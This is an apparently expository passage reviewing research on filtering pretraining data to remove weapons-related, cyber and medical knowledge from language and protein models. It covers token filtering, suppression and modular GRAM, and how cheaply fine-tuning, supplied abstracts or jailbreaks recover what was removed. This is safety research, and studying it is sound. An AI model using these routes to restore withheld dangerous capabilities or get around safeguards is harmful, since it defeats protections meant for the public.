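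Deep Ignorance argues that the data would be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins. Someone who wanted to teach a model how to build a weapon would need material that is harder to find and check, but nobody knows how much of it they would need or how good it would have to be.

Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when the filtered-out data are easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of sentences. Scientists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The developers of ESM3-open, a well-known open model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data.

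The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of its training data clearly reduced its ability to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences, at a cost of $47 to $79, restored the model's ability to predict viral sequences. The cost rose with the size of the model.

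Virus sequences are in public databases, so getting the data was no obstacle here. Filtering probably protects best where the removed material is specialised and hard to collect. That may be true of the practical know-how involved in making a weapon, but is much less true of published biology.

### Information supplied with the request

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model with a search tool could fetch the passage itself, as agents now routinely do.

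Circuit breaking helped with this problem. Models protected by it tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer, so combining it with filtering covered more attacks than either did alone. But fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking. When the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, all of their defences failed, including the combination.

How much this limit matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the passage without a model, so the model's extra help may be small. That argument is reasonable for questions that one abstract can answer, but weaker for a more capable model that could read fifty papers, find where their results conflict and turn them into a plan. The experiments did not test anything like that.

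The same limit could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights, because the developer could serve a filtered model to everyone and attach a library of sensitive papers only for approved scientists. Once the weights are released, anyone who has them can attach any library.

### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but much less well for general tendencies. Maini et al. and Li et al. trained models on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. After safety training, those models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien et al. tested the Maini et al. models and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist fine-tuning either.

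*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen but not to insult someone. Those facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch. A tendency to be rude, or to go along with a harmful request, can arise from ordinary text, and some exposure to bad examples may even help a model learn what to avoid. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

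Thinking Machines makes a similar point about biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model could not work out by reasoning. Casper and colleagues report that even within science, filtering has worked for whole fields but done poorly on narrower topics, perhaps because a model can fill a small gap from what it knows about the surrounding subject.

Cybersecurity looks much less suitable for data filtering. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because attack and defence skills are closely intertwined. Finding a memory error to fix it is mostly the same work as finding one to exploit, and both draw on ordinary programming. A model trained without any documents about hacking could still read code well, and removing the code too would ruin the model for programming, its most common paid use.

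Filtering the original text might also have made little difference to GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability grew after pretraining.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also limited the biology in gpt-oss's training data, but concluded that this had no substantial effect. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused a filter for weapons-related text from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests and whose training data had not had the same cut. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort its scores. The two models did about equally well on biology.

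The most likely reason is that half is not very much to remove. Suppose OpenAI dropped documents at random, and that a fact appears in five of them. The chance that all five disappeared is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent,

so the model would still meet the fact about 97 per cent of the time. A keyword filter aims to remove all five. O'Brien and colleagues got their result by removing nearly everything that looked relevant, including a lot of harmless biology.

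The comparison also may well not have tested the weapons filter. OpenAI had built that filter for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and may well have used it on o4-mini too. If so, the comparison measured only the effect of the halving and provides no evidence on whether the filter worked.

Model size may also matter, because larger models tend to learn a fact from fewer examples. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many weights as those O'Brien and colleagues trained. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

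Finally, O'Brien and colleagues tested base models, which had no training as chatbots and answered directly, while OpenAI had trained both of its models extensively to reason before answering. A model that reasons well may work out some of what the filter removed. Thinking Machines gives this as one reason to call the whole approach "an active research question rather than an established solution".

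Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed, because OpenAI has not published how much text its filter removed or how accurate the filter was. Casper and colleagues note that such gaps are common in model cards and make precise comparisons difficult.

### Anthropic's study of the same month

Anthropic published its own experiment in August 2025, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had removed harmful documents. The filtered model's score on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the filter removed

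(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33 per cent

of what the model knew beyond chance. Scores on general knowledge, writing and code did not fall significantly, nor did those on ordinary chemistry and biology.

This effect is real but small, partly because the unfiltered model knew so little. Chen and colleagues describe the model as medium-sized without giving a number. They also set the filter's threshold to preserve ordinary abilities, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were willing to discard much more data.

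The study's most useful finding is that a developer may not discover a flaw in its classifier until it has trained a model on the filtered data. The researchers tried six methods on test documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet following a written constitution, much like the filters on Anthropic's products, but running it over the whole collection would have cost too much. They used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier instead, and in one version Claude checked whatever it flagged. The model trained with that second check did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, probably because real web pages differed from the artificial test documents.

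Chen and colleagues did not test whether their filtered model resisted fine-tuning, and named that as work for the future.

### Finer cuts and active suppression

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are dangerous, and it misses dangerous sentences inside otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and propose filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and aimed to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

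In the stricter of the two versions, software replaces each medical token with a blank marker, and the model is never trained to predict it. The resulting model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent computation by a factor of about 30. Halving a subject's data should reduce it by a factor of about 2 at most, which helps explain the gpt-oss result.

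The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After that training, they refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse other questions more often, so they could still recognise medical questions without knowing medicine. The document-filtered model did not learn to separate the two well, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

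O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by giving their models false information about biological weapons during the last stage of training. This did not work well and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them familiar with the style of the subject.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a blunter method, again using medicine. They removed the fifth of the text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

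| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering only | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, suppression made the subject about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, with almost no loss on general text and some loss in biology.

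Even with the twentyfold increase, two million tokens is less than 1 per cent of the 305 million that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The studies measured different things, which explains at least part of the gap. A small model that never learned much medicine sets a low bar, and it can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, whereas answering expert questions takes facts. The figures therefore support comparisons between methods within each study, but they are a poor guide to how long a filtered model would hold out in practice.

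### Modules that a developer can leave out

Filtering the training data withholds dangerous knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer that wanted one version of a model for the public and another for approved laboratories would have to pretrain twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that produces both versions in a single training run.

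Each layer of the model gets a large core and several small add-on modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …,

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them. The core learns from only some of them (half, in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can delete the module afterwards.

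For open weights, the developer has to delete the module before release, so that people who download the model get only the core. Leaving the module in the published file and setting its m to 0 in the serving software would be just another runtime control, because anyone could set it back to 1. The developer can keep the full version on its own servers for approved users, though a thief could still steal it.

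Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised private code. The modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model that had never trained on it, and about as well on everything else. Covering five combinations took five training runs with data filtering and one with GRAM.

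GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half the text, the filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85 per cent of the way through training, while the GRAM model matched one 60 per cent of the way through. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method. That method removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to other subjects than filtering caused, and it still removed more than filtering when some labels were wrong.

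Deleting the cybersecurity module, which had learned from research papers, made the model worse at predicting such papers. The core had still trained on a large amount of ordinary code, and the experiment did not test whether deleting the module made the model worse at finding flaws in software.

The tampering test was also mild, with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did and much better than unlearning after training. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models. They do not know how well the modules would hold up during the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

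### Larger models

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model. The largest clean experiment is still the one with 6.9 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 has about 109 times as many. GRAM has reached 5 billion weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

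OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none has given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the effect. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is the closest thing to a public test on a large model. A proper control, a second gpt-oss-120b trained without the filtering, would have cost OpenAI about $4 million in computing.

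One encouraging trend in the smaller studies is that the knowledge gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models grow. It appears in the language models of Rathi and Radford, in those of Roland and colleagues, and in the protein models. A small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text. A large one also learns the details of each subject, and filtering removes those details for the targeted subject.

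However, larger models may not be much harder to re-teach. Glarou and Jaggi found that plain filtering took slightly fewer tokens to undo in their largest model than in their smallest. Rathi and Radford found that the tokens needed fell as a share of pretraining as models grew, but Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rose. Each token costs more to process in a larger model, so the bill still goes up, but it started at a few dollars or less.

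A developer can't easily correct a filter that turns out to be too weak. They have to choose the filter before pretraining and may discover the problem only when testing the finished model. The developer then has to pay for another training run or rely on safeguards added afterwards.
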